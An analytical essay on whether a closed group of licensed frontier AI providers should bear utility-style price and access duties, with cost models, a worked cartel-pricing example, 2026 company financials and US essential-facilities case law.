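# Utility-style price and access duties for a closed group of licensed frontier AI providers

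## What a closed group of AI providers is and what utility duties would ask of it

Under public utility regulation, governments let one or a few companies supply an essential service and, in return, tell them whom they must serve, on what terms and often at what price. Railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers have all been regulated this way. Since 2023, several lawyers and economists have proposed extending this regulation to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The case for doing so is strongest if there is a closed group of providers, meaning companies that develop frontier models and sell their use. In a closed group, a few providers hold safety licences to develop frontier models, and nobody else may enter without one. No such group exists yet. It might make dangerous models easier to control, but it would also leave much of the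 economy buying from the same few sellers.

### From training run to finished product

The developer of a frontier model first trains it on a very large body of text. Computers adjust the model's billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. After this stage, called pretraining, the developer usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Each use then runs the finished parameters on new text.

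Most businesses that use a frontier model send requests to the provider's API and never hold a copy of the model. The API is an interface through which the provider's computers receive a request, run the model, return an answer and bill for the tokens. A downstream firm is a company whose product runs on a provider's model. For instance, a firm that sells contract-review software to lawyers might build the user interface and maintain the legal database itself, but pay a provider for use of the model that reads the contracts.

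*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In its example, the ChatGPT application used OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud. That cloud used chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) describes every layer as increasingly concentrated. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A proprietary model is available only through its API, and the provider decides who can use it.

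Frontier AI providers have high fixed costs and low costs for each further unit of use. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list the fixed costs of training as computing power, data, skilled staff and energy, and cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. That figure is three years old, but the argument does not depend on it. If training costs *F*, each further unit of use costs *c*, and the provider sells *q* units, the average cost of a unit is *F*/*q* + *c*. If *F* is $100 million and serving a million tokens costs $1, a provider that sells 10 trillion tokens over the model's life has an average cost of $11 per million, while one that sells a hundred times as many has an average cost of $1.10. A newcomer with few customers therefore cannot match the large provider's price and still recover its training costs, even if its engineers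 are just as good.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek saw a strong tendency toward natural monopoly at the frontier, because companies that train similar models duplicate an enormous expense. They expected lively competition among less capable models, which need less of the scarce chips and talent. They also noted that although the cost of a single answer, *c*, is low, a business may need millions of answers a day, so the total bill can be large. Their argument depends only on training costs being large relative to the revenue a newcomer could expect.

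### Why a safety licence is also a barrier to entry

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the standard case for licensing. It defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A government could require a licence to deploy such a model widely, much as drug regulators approve a medicine before sale, or even to develop one. The paper's two main reasons for licensing development are that thieves can steal a model before release and that developers use models internally well before the public sees them. It would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other forms of regulation look inadequate.

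*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares approval regulation for AI with the regulation of nuclear power, where a company needs permission to build a reactor and a further licence to run it. Under the paper's version, developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, before starting development.

Each of these requirements makes entry harder. Secure facilities, risk assessments and audits cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they add to *F*. Vipra and Korinek warn that heavier compliance burdens can entrench monopolies for this reason. An established provider can also point to earlier models as evidence that its methods work, which a newcomer cannot do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers and say that regulation should be designed to actively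 counter the advantage it gives incumbents.

Subsidies help a new provider with cost but not with getting permission to operate, which is the larger obstacle. In an ordinary concentrated market, sellers have some reason to hold prices down, because high prices invite someone to build a rival product. Under a licensing system, the rival also needs an official's approval. The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026) notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. The newspaper blames the airlines for taking control of their regulator. Whether or not that diagnosis is right, the example shows that licensing can close an industry in practice even if no statute does.

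It is harder to say how far the companies want this outcome. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that regulatory capture (when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees) can happen without corruption. It also concedes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of lobbying for new barriers.

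The proposals now in circulation differ a good deal. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five companies:

- Microsoft's 2023 blueprint calls for a regulator that would license models for deployment and license the data centres that train them.
- Anthropic wants an agency able to block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and a global standards body that could control the pausing or slowing of releases.
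- Google prefers a body, funded by industry and supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own compliance.
- OpenAI would build up the existing federal testing centre, and has not addressed whether that centre should be able to halt a release.
- Meta rejects review before release.

In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), US Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes that AI companies should need federal permission to do business.

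No international group of licensed frontier providers exists, so any claim about how one would behave is inferred from other industries or from theory. Among written designs, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close in one respect. It describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, train frontier models on them, and later pass the chips on to licensed entities in participating states. Private developers would not be banned outright. They could join the partnership, train smaller models, or build on other developers' models. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

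### What cartel rent means

Cartel rent is profit above a normal return on investment that exists because sellers coordinate and entry is blocked. Suppose a provider's costs, including failed experiments and a fair return to investors for their risk, are $10 billion a year, and it collects $14 billion because its model is better than anyone else's. The extra $4 billion is a reward for being ahead, and it shrinks as rivals catch up. But if the rivals catch up, all the providers keep their prices where they were, and no outsider can get a licence, the $4 billion becomes cartel rent, which market forces will not remove.

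A wide gap between the price of a token and the cost of serving it is weak evidence that a closed group is earning rent, because every provider needs such a gap to pay for training. Whether the group earned rent would depend on its total costs over several years and on whether customers had alternatives.

Companies in a group of three or four can also coordinate without meeting secretly, because each can read the others' price lists and see that a price cut would only prompt matching cuts. Vipra and Korinek knew of no collusion among AI companies when they wrote, but they list what such companies could collude on: prices, release dates, performance metrics, and how leniently they evaluate one another's models. They also want companies to cooperate on safety, which would give a licensed group legitimate reasons to talk, and they suggest that competition authorities revisit the exemptions that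 would allow this cooperation.

The harm to everyone else goes beyond the money transferred. Some customers who would have paid the cost of supply go without, and the products they would have built are never made. Vipra and Korinek add a qualification seldom made in discussions of monopoly: if using the models harms third parties, selling less may be a benefit.

### The utility toolkit

A **duty to serve** obliges a provider to supply every customer who meets stated conditions. It addresses refusal and sudden withdrawal of access. Vipra and Korinek point out that a provider can deny access unilaterally, gains a motive to do so once it competes with its customers, and can make a downstream business unviable by cutting it off. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* describes how Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool, after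 reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. Nearly all the difficulty lies in setting the conditions, because a provider of dangerous technology must be able to refuse some customers.

Non-discrimination means giving similarly situated customers, including the provider's own products, the same price, quality and access. It is meant to prevent favouritism, above all self-preferencing, where a provider gives its own downstream product better terms than it gives rivals. According to Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI gave a few selected partners early access to GPT-4 before its release, including Stripe, a payments company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had personally invested. Railways and other carriers historically had to file and publish their prices, called tariffs, and charge every customer those prices. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that such rules are hard to enforce.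 The regulator must audit conduct or wait for complaints, and the firms best placed to complain depend on the company they would be accusing.

Price control is the only one of these tools aimed directly at cartel rent. A group that charged every customer the same excessive price would satisfy a non-discrimination rule, and a duty to serve means little if the provider can set a price no one can pay. Regulators have generally used one of two methods. Under cost-of-service regulation, they set prices so that revenue covers approved costs plus an allowed return on capital. Under a price cap, they set a ceiling that changes by a formula for several years and let the company keep what it saves. Both methods aim, as Narechania and Sitaraman describe rate-setting, to stop the company from restricting output and raising prices while leaving investors a reasonable return.

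A wholesale access duty protects competition in the downstream market by requiring a provider to sell its input to firms that resell it or compete with its own retail product. Even with this duty, a provider might sell a coding assistant for $20 a month and charge a rival $19 for the model use that an identical assistant needs. The rival would have access but would still go out of business. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To prevent it, a wholesale rule has to control the gap between the two prices as well as access. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a related remedy from telephony, where regulators made companies connect to one another's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Their equivalent for AI is a common API across providers, so that a downstream firm could move from an OpenAI model to a Google one without rebuilding its product.

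Structural separation, the strictest of these tools, forbids a provider to own businesses that compete with its customers. This removes the conflict of interest that the other tools only police. With one exception, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying commodities produced by companies in which they held a stake, so that they had no shipping interests of their own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman value the rule mainly because it is easy to administer, since a company either owns the forbidden business or does not. But a separated provider can still overcharge and choose among customers. For a company such as OpenAI, which sells a chat application to the public and API access to other firms, separation would mean splitting the business in two and losing any savings from running both together.

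### How the idea reached AI

Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023 that producers of the most advanced models "may need to be regulated akin to public utilities", with reasonable prices and equal access rights. Narechania and Sitaraman made a fuller legal argument a year later. They argue that rules set in advance work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage, and that the industry's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even while the technology changes quickly. They doubt that open-weight models will provide the missing competition, because large companies can use open releases to draw developers into their own systems. But they focus mainly on cloud computing, which they would separate from the layers above it. They say only that non-discrimination and equal-access rules "could also" apply to foundation models and APIs.

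Huber and Buck took up the idea in the socialist magazine Jacobin in July 2025. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* pairs utility regulation with a public jobs programme for displaced workers. Their argument starts from safety, whereas the legal scholars had started from market structure. They cite OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. At Vanderbilt, Ramzanali and Rajan narrowed the proposal to a neutrality rule for AI model APIs and drafted a template bill for it.

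The most developed statement is Sitaraman (2026), *AI as a Public Utility*, published in October. Sitaraman writes that lawmakers decided which businesses counted as utilities by family resemblance, not by a checklist, and at various times included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths. Utilities tend to be inputs to many other activities, and they tend to be services, which customers cannot trade among themselves. Something also usually limits competition: a natural monopoly or oligopoly, network effects (the service gains value as more people use it), high switching costs, or a need for firms in the same layer to connect with one another.

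Frontier models fit most of this description, but parts of it fit badly. They are clearly an input, and API access is a service that nobody can stockpile. An open-weight model is more like a good, because its developer cannot take back a downloaded copy. Vipra and Korinek judged network effects to be minor, and one provider's model works without a connection to another's. The economic case therefore rests on the cost of training and the difficulty of switching, and critics can dispute both. That dispute matters less within a closed group, because the licence limits the number of sellers regardless of the economics.

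Sitaraman sorts the goals of utility law into industrial policy (building infrastructure at scale, keeping service reliable, preventing destructive competition), fair commercial practices (preventing high prices, poor service and favouritism), and social goals such as universal access and the health of democracy. These goals can conflict. A regulator trying to prevent destructive competition may keep newcomers out, which makes high prices possible. Sitaraman attributes the confusion over whether to call the whole field antimonopoly law or regulatory capture to this mix of goals. In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) extended the argument to institutions in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, asking Congress for a new expert agency in place of laws written for other industries.

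By March 2026, "utility" was also being used to describe a way of charging for AI. At a BlackRock infrastructure summit that month, Altman said, "We see a future where intelligence is a utility", one that people would buy "on a meter", as IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* reports. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, adds that OpenAI's stated goal is to make it "too cheap to meter". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* was more critical and cast Altman as the man who would collect the bills. An electricity company also charges by meter, but it is a utility in law because it may not refuse a household that meets its conditions or set whatever price it likes. An AI company can bill by the token without having either duty to its customers.

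Public ownership is also distinct from utility duties. The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026) uses "utility" to mean government shareholdings, such as the 50% stakes in large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argues that government should provide AI itself. A state that owned half of a provider would share in any cartel rent, so it might be slower to reduce that rent.

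Utility duties in the legal sense would be part of an old bargain, in which a closed group of providers gets protection from new competitors in exchange for obligations to customers. The bargain is worth making only if the obligations work, and a regulator would have to judge prices using cost figures that the providers supply. It also carries a hazard that electricity regulators never faced in this form. Providers refuse some customers to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and outsiders can find such a refusal indistinguishable from one made to hurt a rival. The questions are whether the duties reduce cartel rents and whether they weaken safety controls.

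## Testing whether the group charges more than its costs justify

Before a regulator can remove cartel rent, it must show that the rent exists. To do that, it needs to know how many firms the market can support, what each spends and earns, and how far competition already holds prices down. Until 2026 this was mostly guesswork for frontier models, because the independent providers published no accounts. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a public share offering, along with leaks from OpenAI, has changed that, although the figures are easy to misread.

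### One seller or a few

The test for natural monopoly compares the cost of one firm producing the whole output, *Q*, with the combined cost of several firms sharing it. If each firm has a fixed cost *F* and a constant cost *c* for each further unit, one firm spends *F* + *cQ* while three firms spend 3*F* + *cQ*, so the single firm is cheaper by 2*F*. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions move the market price, and each must guess how the others will respond. A natural monopoly can still be an oligopoly if several firms are each willing to pay *F* for a chance of winning the market.

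In 2023, Vipra and Korinek inferred from the kinds of cost providers face that the frontier market tends toward natural monopoly. They cited the expense of duplicating training and also economies of scope, since one model can plan holidays and check computer code, so one company can serve both markets more cheaply than two specialists. Growing secrecy about model design also held newcomers back. Yet they thought computing costs would not deter entry for long at the performance models had then reached, and that the serious barrier was the cost of building the next, larger model.

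*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. So *c* is not constant but rises when sales exceed planned capacity. Rising unit costs usually weaken the case for natural monopoly, because a second firm can supply the extra units more cheaply. But the second firm needs spare chips to do so, and a chip shortage affects every provider. A stronger objection to the natural monopoly case is that models differ. If some customers prefer one provider's model for coding and others prefer a rival's for research, training both is not pure duplication.

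### Who sells frontier models now

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic took 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that put Anthropic first. Competition authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The three largest shares give 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

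The consumer market looks different. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT held about 75% of the US chatbot market in December 2025, against 9.4% for Microsoft's Copilot, 7.4% for Perplexity and almost 6% for Google's Gemini. These shares come from StatCounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, so it misses people who read an answer without clicking a link. A regulator would have to decide whether chatbot subscriptions and API access are one market or two. Business spending is the better guide for duties owed to downstream firms.

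The ranking by 2026 revenue is similar to Menlo's. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, but the two companies count revenue differently. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, explains that Anthropic includes its cloud partners' sales, while OpenAI counts only its own share of the income from some partners. Anthropic books the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

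The difference is probably too small to put OpenAI's revenue above Anthropic's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If that was about $8.5 billion in the third quarter, the cloud companies would have to keep more than 80% of it before Anthropic's revenue fell to OpenAI's level. The difference matters more for measuring margins, because the same profit is a smaller share of the larger revenue figure.

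So a handful of firms supply most of the market. That makes overcharging possible, but it is not evidence that anyone is overcharging.

### A worked example

Suppose customers buy *Q* units of model use at a price *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each additional unit costs 20 to serve. Each of the three providers has fixed costs of 300, including a normal return to its investors.

If the three act as a cartel, they choose the total quantity that maximizes (*P* − 20) × *Q*, which is 40 units at a price of 60. They collect 40 × 40 = 1,600 above the cost of serving customers and keep 700 after fixed costs of 900.

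If the three providers compete in quantities, each decides how much to sell while taking the other two's sales as given. A provider's best choice is to subtract its rivals' sales from 80 and sell half of the remainder. When all three do this, each sells 20 units at a price of 40, earning 400 before fixed costs and 100 after them.

The lowest price that covers everyone's costs solves (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*) = 900, which gives about 33.5. If a regulator set the price at 20, the cost of one more unit, the providers would recover none of their training costs.

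| How the price is set | Price | Units sold | Margin on each unit, as a share of price | Joint profit after fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 60 | 40 | 67% | 700 |
| Three firms competing in quantities | 40 | 60 | 50% | 300 |
| Price that just covers all costs | 33.5 | 66.5 | 40% | 0 |
| Price equal to marginal cost | 20 | 80 | 0% | −900 |

The 700 is all profit above a normal return, but only 400 of it comes from coordination. The other 300 would remain even if anyone could enter. If a fourth firm entered and all four competed on quantity, each would sell 16 units at a price of 36 and earn 256 before fixed costs, too little to cover them. So no fourth firm would enter, and the original three would keep earning 100 each.

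The cartel's profit is different, because open entry would erode it. A fourth firm selling at 60 would get a quarter of the 1,600, or 400, and make 100 after fixed costs. With a fifth firm, each firm would still make 20. The newcomers' spending on training runs would use up the profit even if nobody cut the price. If licensing closes entry, the three incumbents keep the whole 700.

Moving from the cost-covering price to the cartel price makes customers worse off by about 1,408. The providers receive 700 of that, and the other 708 is the value lost on the roughly 26 units that go unsold.

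The example also shows how the fixed costs of having three providers raise what customers pay. A single provider with fixed costs of 300 could break even at a price of about 24. A licensing authority might still prefer three, because a single provider's customers would depend completely on the regulator getting the price right.

### Why neither losses nor margins settle it

In the example, providers earning only a normal return still have a 40% margin on each unit. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, estimated before the public filing that Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter was about 44%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying the service. The company still has to pay for research, the training of future models and much of its staff from that share.

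OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. The loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which notes that these figures exclude $2.6 billion of pay in shares in the third quarter. These losses make it hard to argue that OpenAI's customers are paying a monopoly price today, but they do not rule out monopoly pricing later.

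One reason is that a growing provider pays for its next model out of the income from the current one. Suppose it spends $2 billion to train a model. The following year the model brings in $5 billion more than it costs to serve, and the provider spends $8 billion training a successor. It reports a loss of $3 billion for that year, although the first model made a profit of $3 billion over its life. Now suppose a licensing authority limits the size of training runs for safety reasons, and the provider's training bill falls to $2 billion. The loss becomes a $3 billion profit without any change in price. A safety regime that slows the race between providers could therefore create profits just by reducing what they spend on training.

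A provider may also lose money on purpose. Vipra and Korinek warn of predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until weaker rivals leave and then raises its price. This usually fails if new rivals enter once the price rises, but a closed licence would keep them out. A regulator should therefore be more suspicious of below-cost prices shortly before entry closes than it would be in an open market.

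The rent may also go to a provider's supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises OpenAI's leaked audited figures for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About 81% of the direct cost of supplying its services went to Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. If a supplier with market power charges a provider too much, the provider can lose money while customers still overpay. A price rule that treated every supplier bill as a genuine cost would miss the overcharge.

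Even one company's profit over half a year can be measured in several ways. For the first six months of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion and positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion. Nolan traces $72.4 billion of the net loss to an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. A price regulator can ignore that charge because it is unrelated to the cost of running a model. The adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions. Excluding share-based pay is much harder to justify, because the company would have to pay its engineers in cash if it didn't pay them in shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable based on its cash, noting that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

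A regulator who judged whether there was a rent from a single quarter could get either answer. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to the expensive short-term computing power and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. On the adjusted measure, the margin fell only from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

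A better test covers one model, or one generation of models, from the first spending to the last sale. Let *S* be the surplus in each year after the cost of serving customers, *I* the initial investment and *r* the return that investors need for a project of that risk. The provider has earned more than a normal return if the sum of *S*/(1 + *r*)^*t* over the years *t* is greater than *I*. For example, if a model costs $10 billion and yields a surplus of $7 billion in each of the next two years, those surpluses are worth $12.1 billion at the time of the investment when the required return is 10%. That is $2.1 billion more than the provider needed. If the required return is 30%, they are worth only $9.5 billion, which is less than the model cost.

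The result therefore depends heavily on how risky one thinks frontier training is, which is also the main dispute in setting a regulated return. The test can mislead if the regulator looks only at successful models, since investors also funded the failures. It would also have to run long enough to show whether a high return lasts once every licensed provider has a comparable model.

### The case against intervening

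Barnett argues against "preemptive antitrust", meaning action against harms that regulators expect but cannot yet demonstrate, mainly to counter suspicion of partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. Barnett notes that Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and lost its right of first refusal that October. By then OpenAI was free to buy computing power elsewhere, and it was reportedly undercutting Microsoft's own AI products. Barnett also argues that critics must compare the existing market with a realistic alternative. Without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might never have become a serious rival to Google.

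The broader argument is that leaders in digital markets fall suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple released the iPhone in 2007. The same thing may be happening with frontier models. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in mid-2023, but two years later Menlo's figures showed Anthropic ahead among business customers. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was recovering while Anthropic's growth slowed, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts".

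Prices have fallen a long way, apparently because the providers compete with each other. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it launched in March 2023, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Newer models often use many more tokens per task, so the cost of a finished task has fallen by less. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or roughly 5% of its second-quarter revenue.

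Falling prices are still weaker evidence than they seem. If the cost of serving each unit in the worked example drops from 20 to 10, the cartel's most profitable price falls from 60 to 55, while the price that just covers costs falls from 33.5 to about 21.5. The cartel's profit rises from 700 to 1,125 even though customers pay a lower price. It is more useful to compare prices with costs, so the $600 million is more informative to a regulator when it appears alongside a shrinking margin.

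Barnett's evidence on entry is mixed. He lists 14 companies that supply foundation models and estimates that investors had put $98.7 billion into the independent ones by August 2025, which he takes to suggest that capital is no barrier to entry. But the list includes, alongside OpenAI, companies whose models were nowhere near the frontier, and Barnett later describes entry as "highly capital-intensive" and says that venture capital firms may be unwilling to supply the sums involved. Both claims can be true if only a few favoured companies can raise money easily, in which case the total invested is a poor guide to the next newcomer's prospects.

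The last argument for leaving the market alone is that open-weight models limit what proprietary providers can charge. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so the companies that host it compete with one another and push its price toward the cost of computing. In the worked example, suppose hosts sell an open-weight model for 22 a unit and every customer values the frontier model at 15 more. The frontier providers then cannot charge more than 37, whatever they agree among themselves, which is just above the 33.5 they need to cover their costs.

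American companies already take advantage of this. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Chinese developers have made it cheaper to follow frontier developers, though by less than early reports suggested. Barnett cites analysts who put the full cost of developing DeepSeek's chatbot and its infrastructure at about $500 million, compared with the widely reported few million.

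This evidence makes a good case against price control in the market as it stood in late 2026. The lead had changed hands, at least two large providers were cutting prices, and customers with simpler needs had alternatives. Nothing in the accounts shows lasting excess profits.

### Which restraints would survive a licence

Barnett wrote about a market open to new firms. A closed group would face only some of that market's pressures on price.

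Existing providers could still compete with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI's spending plans give them a strong reason to pursue each other's customers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A company that has to pay for data centres whether or not it uses them will usually cut prices rather than leave them idle. This pressure does not depend on new entry, but it would weaken if the licence capped how much computing power each provider could use, or if the providers stopped competing for one another's customers.

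The sudden falls that Barnett describes would become rarer. Apple did not make phones before the iPhone, and in a closed group a company in Apple's position would need permission to enter. The group's members might still overtake one another, which would keep them working on quality, but they would no longer have to fear an outside firm with a completely different business model.

Large buyers would lose part of their bargaining power. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers of that size can bargain by threatening to switch providers or build their own model. Under licensing, they could switch only to another member of the group, and they could credibly threaten to build only if they held a licence themselves. Smaller downstream firms could never threaten to build, so they would lose less if the group were closed,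 but they have less protection to begin with.

Closing entry would also make a temporary lead last longer. Vipra and Korinek expected followers to reach any fixed level of performance fairly soon, because the barrier was building the next model. If a licence were required above a fixed level of capability, followers without one could not pass that level, however cheap such models became to build.

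Of the restraints on the cartel's prices, competition from open-weight models depends most on the details of the licence. If the rules cover only models well above anything available for download, open-weight models can keep improving up to the threshold and will hold down prices for the work they do well. If the rules forbid the release of weights above the threshold, existing copies remain in use but fall further behind with each new licensed model. In the example, the open-weight model stops limiting the cartel once customers value the frontier model at 38 more per unit, because 22 plus 38 equals the 60 the cartel wanted to charge anyway. The most demanding work, such as advanced research or long programming tasks, would lose its cheap substitute first, while routine work would still have one.

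If the United States alone restricted open weights, foreign developers could keep releasing them, and American companies could use them unless the law banned that too. If Chinese developers joined the licensed group under an international agreement, they might have to stop releasing the weights of their best models anywhere. That would do more for safety, but it would also remove the main outside check on the group's prices.

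The case for price control therefore gets stronger as the licence gets stricter. If a regime licensed three providers but left capable open-weight models legal, it could reasonably start by monitoring prices and impose controls only if needed. If it closed entry and limited open-weight models to an old capability level, little besides competition among the licensed providers would keep prices down. In either case, the regulator should start collecting the providers' accounts before the first licence takes effect, because once entry has closed it can no longer observe what they charge when a newcomer could undercut them.

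## Choosing the legal basis for a duty to serve

A regulator could not order a provider to serve anyone without a legal basis, even if accounts proved that customers were overpaying. One possible basis is existing competition law, which in most large economies forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. A legislature could instead pass a statute that imposes the duty directly. Alternatively, the governments that set up the closed group could make the duty a condition of each licence or write it into the treaty that creates the group.

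| | Competition law | Statute | Licence or treaty condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a refused customer must prove | That the provider is dominant and the refusal harms competition | That the statute covers the provider and the service | That the provider broke the condition |
| How long it takes | Six to nine years in leading cases | Years to pass, then much less for each complaint | Negotiation comes before the first licence, and the duty starts with it |
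| What officials or judges can order | Access for the firms in the case, plus fines or damages | Whatever the legislature has authorised, for all customers | The same, plus limits on the licence itself |
| Main weakness | Hard to use against any one of several providers | Misses services that the legislature did not list | Foreign customers depend on the provider's home government |

### American competition law

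In competition law, an essential facility is an input that rivals need, cannot reasonably duplicate, and may sometimes demand to use. American lawyers trace the doctrine to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). A group of railways had bought the bridges and ferries that carried trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis, and other railways could not cross there without the group's Terminal Railroad Association. The Supreme Court let the association remain intact but ordered it to admit any railway on just and reasonable terms, and to serve those that preferred not to join.

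The St. Louis railways had acted jointly, and American law is much harsher on competitors who act together than on one firm that chooses its own customers. *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) concerned a single firm, which sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to set up municipal systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Court held that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of transmission to keep its retail customers.

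Ten years later, a federal appeals court turned the doctrine into a test. MCI wanted to connect its long-distance network to AT&T's local telephone lines, since it had no other way to reach most callers. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the court required proof of four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
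4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's local network met all four conditions. Nobody was going to run a second set of wires to every American home, and AT&T had no technical reason to refuse the connection.

*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) dates the modern law on the duty to deal from a dispute between ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado. The owner of three of the town's four mountains had for years sold a joint six-day pass with the owner of the fourth. After a disagreement over revenue, the larger company pulled out and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against it. A company that turns away full-price business has probably given up profit to weaken a rival.

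*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) sharply narrowed the antitrust duty to deal with rivals. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 already required Verizon to open its local network to rivals. A law firm that was a customer of one rival, AT&T, sued, alleging that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or not at all. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim. It placed *Aspen* near the outer limit of liability and found Verizon's case different, because the ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, while Verizon had shared its network only under legal compulsion. The Court added that it had never endorsed the essential-facilities doctrine. Regulators could order access and had already made Verizon pay for its delays, so the Court thought antitrust would add little and saw a real risk that judges would set the terms badly.

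In *Otter Tail*, the federal power regulator had no authority to make the company carry other suppliers' power, and the Court let antitrust law fill the gap. A licensing agency with powers only over safety would leave a similar gap. If Congress also gave the agency power to order access, a court following *Trinko* would probably leave the matter to the agency, even if the agency seldom used that power. A weak access clause could therefore be worse for customers than none. Adding a clause that says antitrust law still applies would not be enough, because the Court read such a clause in the 1996 Act as preserving old duties without creating new ones. To give customers both remedies, Congress would have to state that breaking the access duty is itself an antitrust offence.

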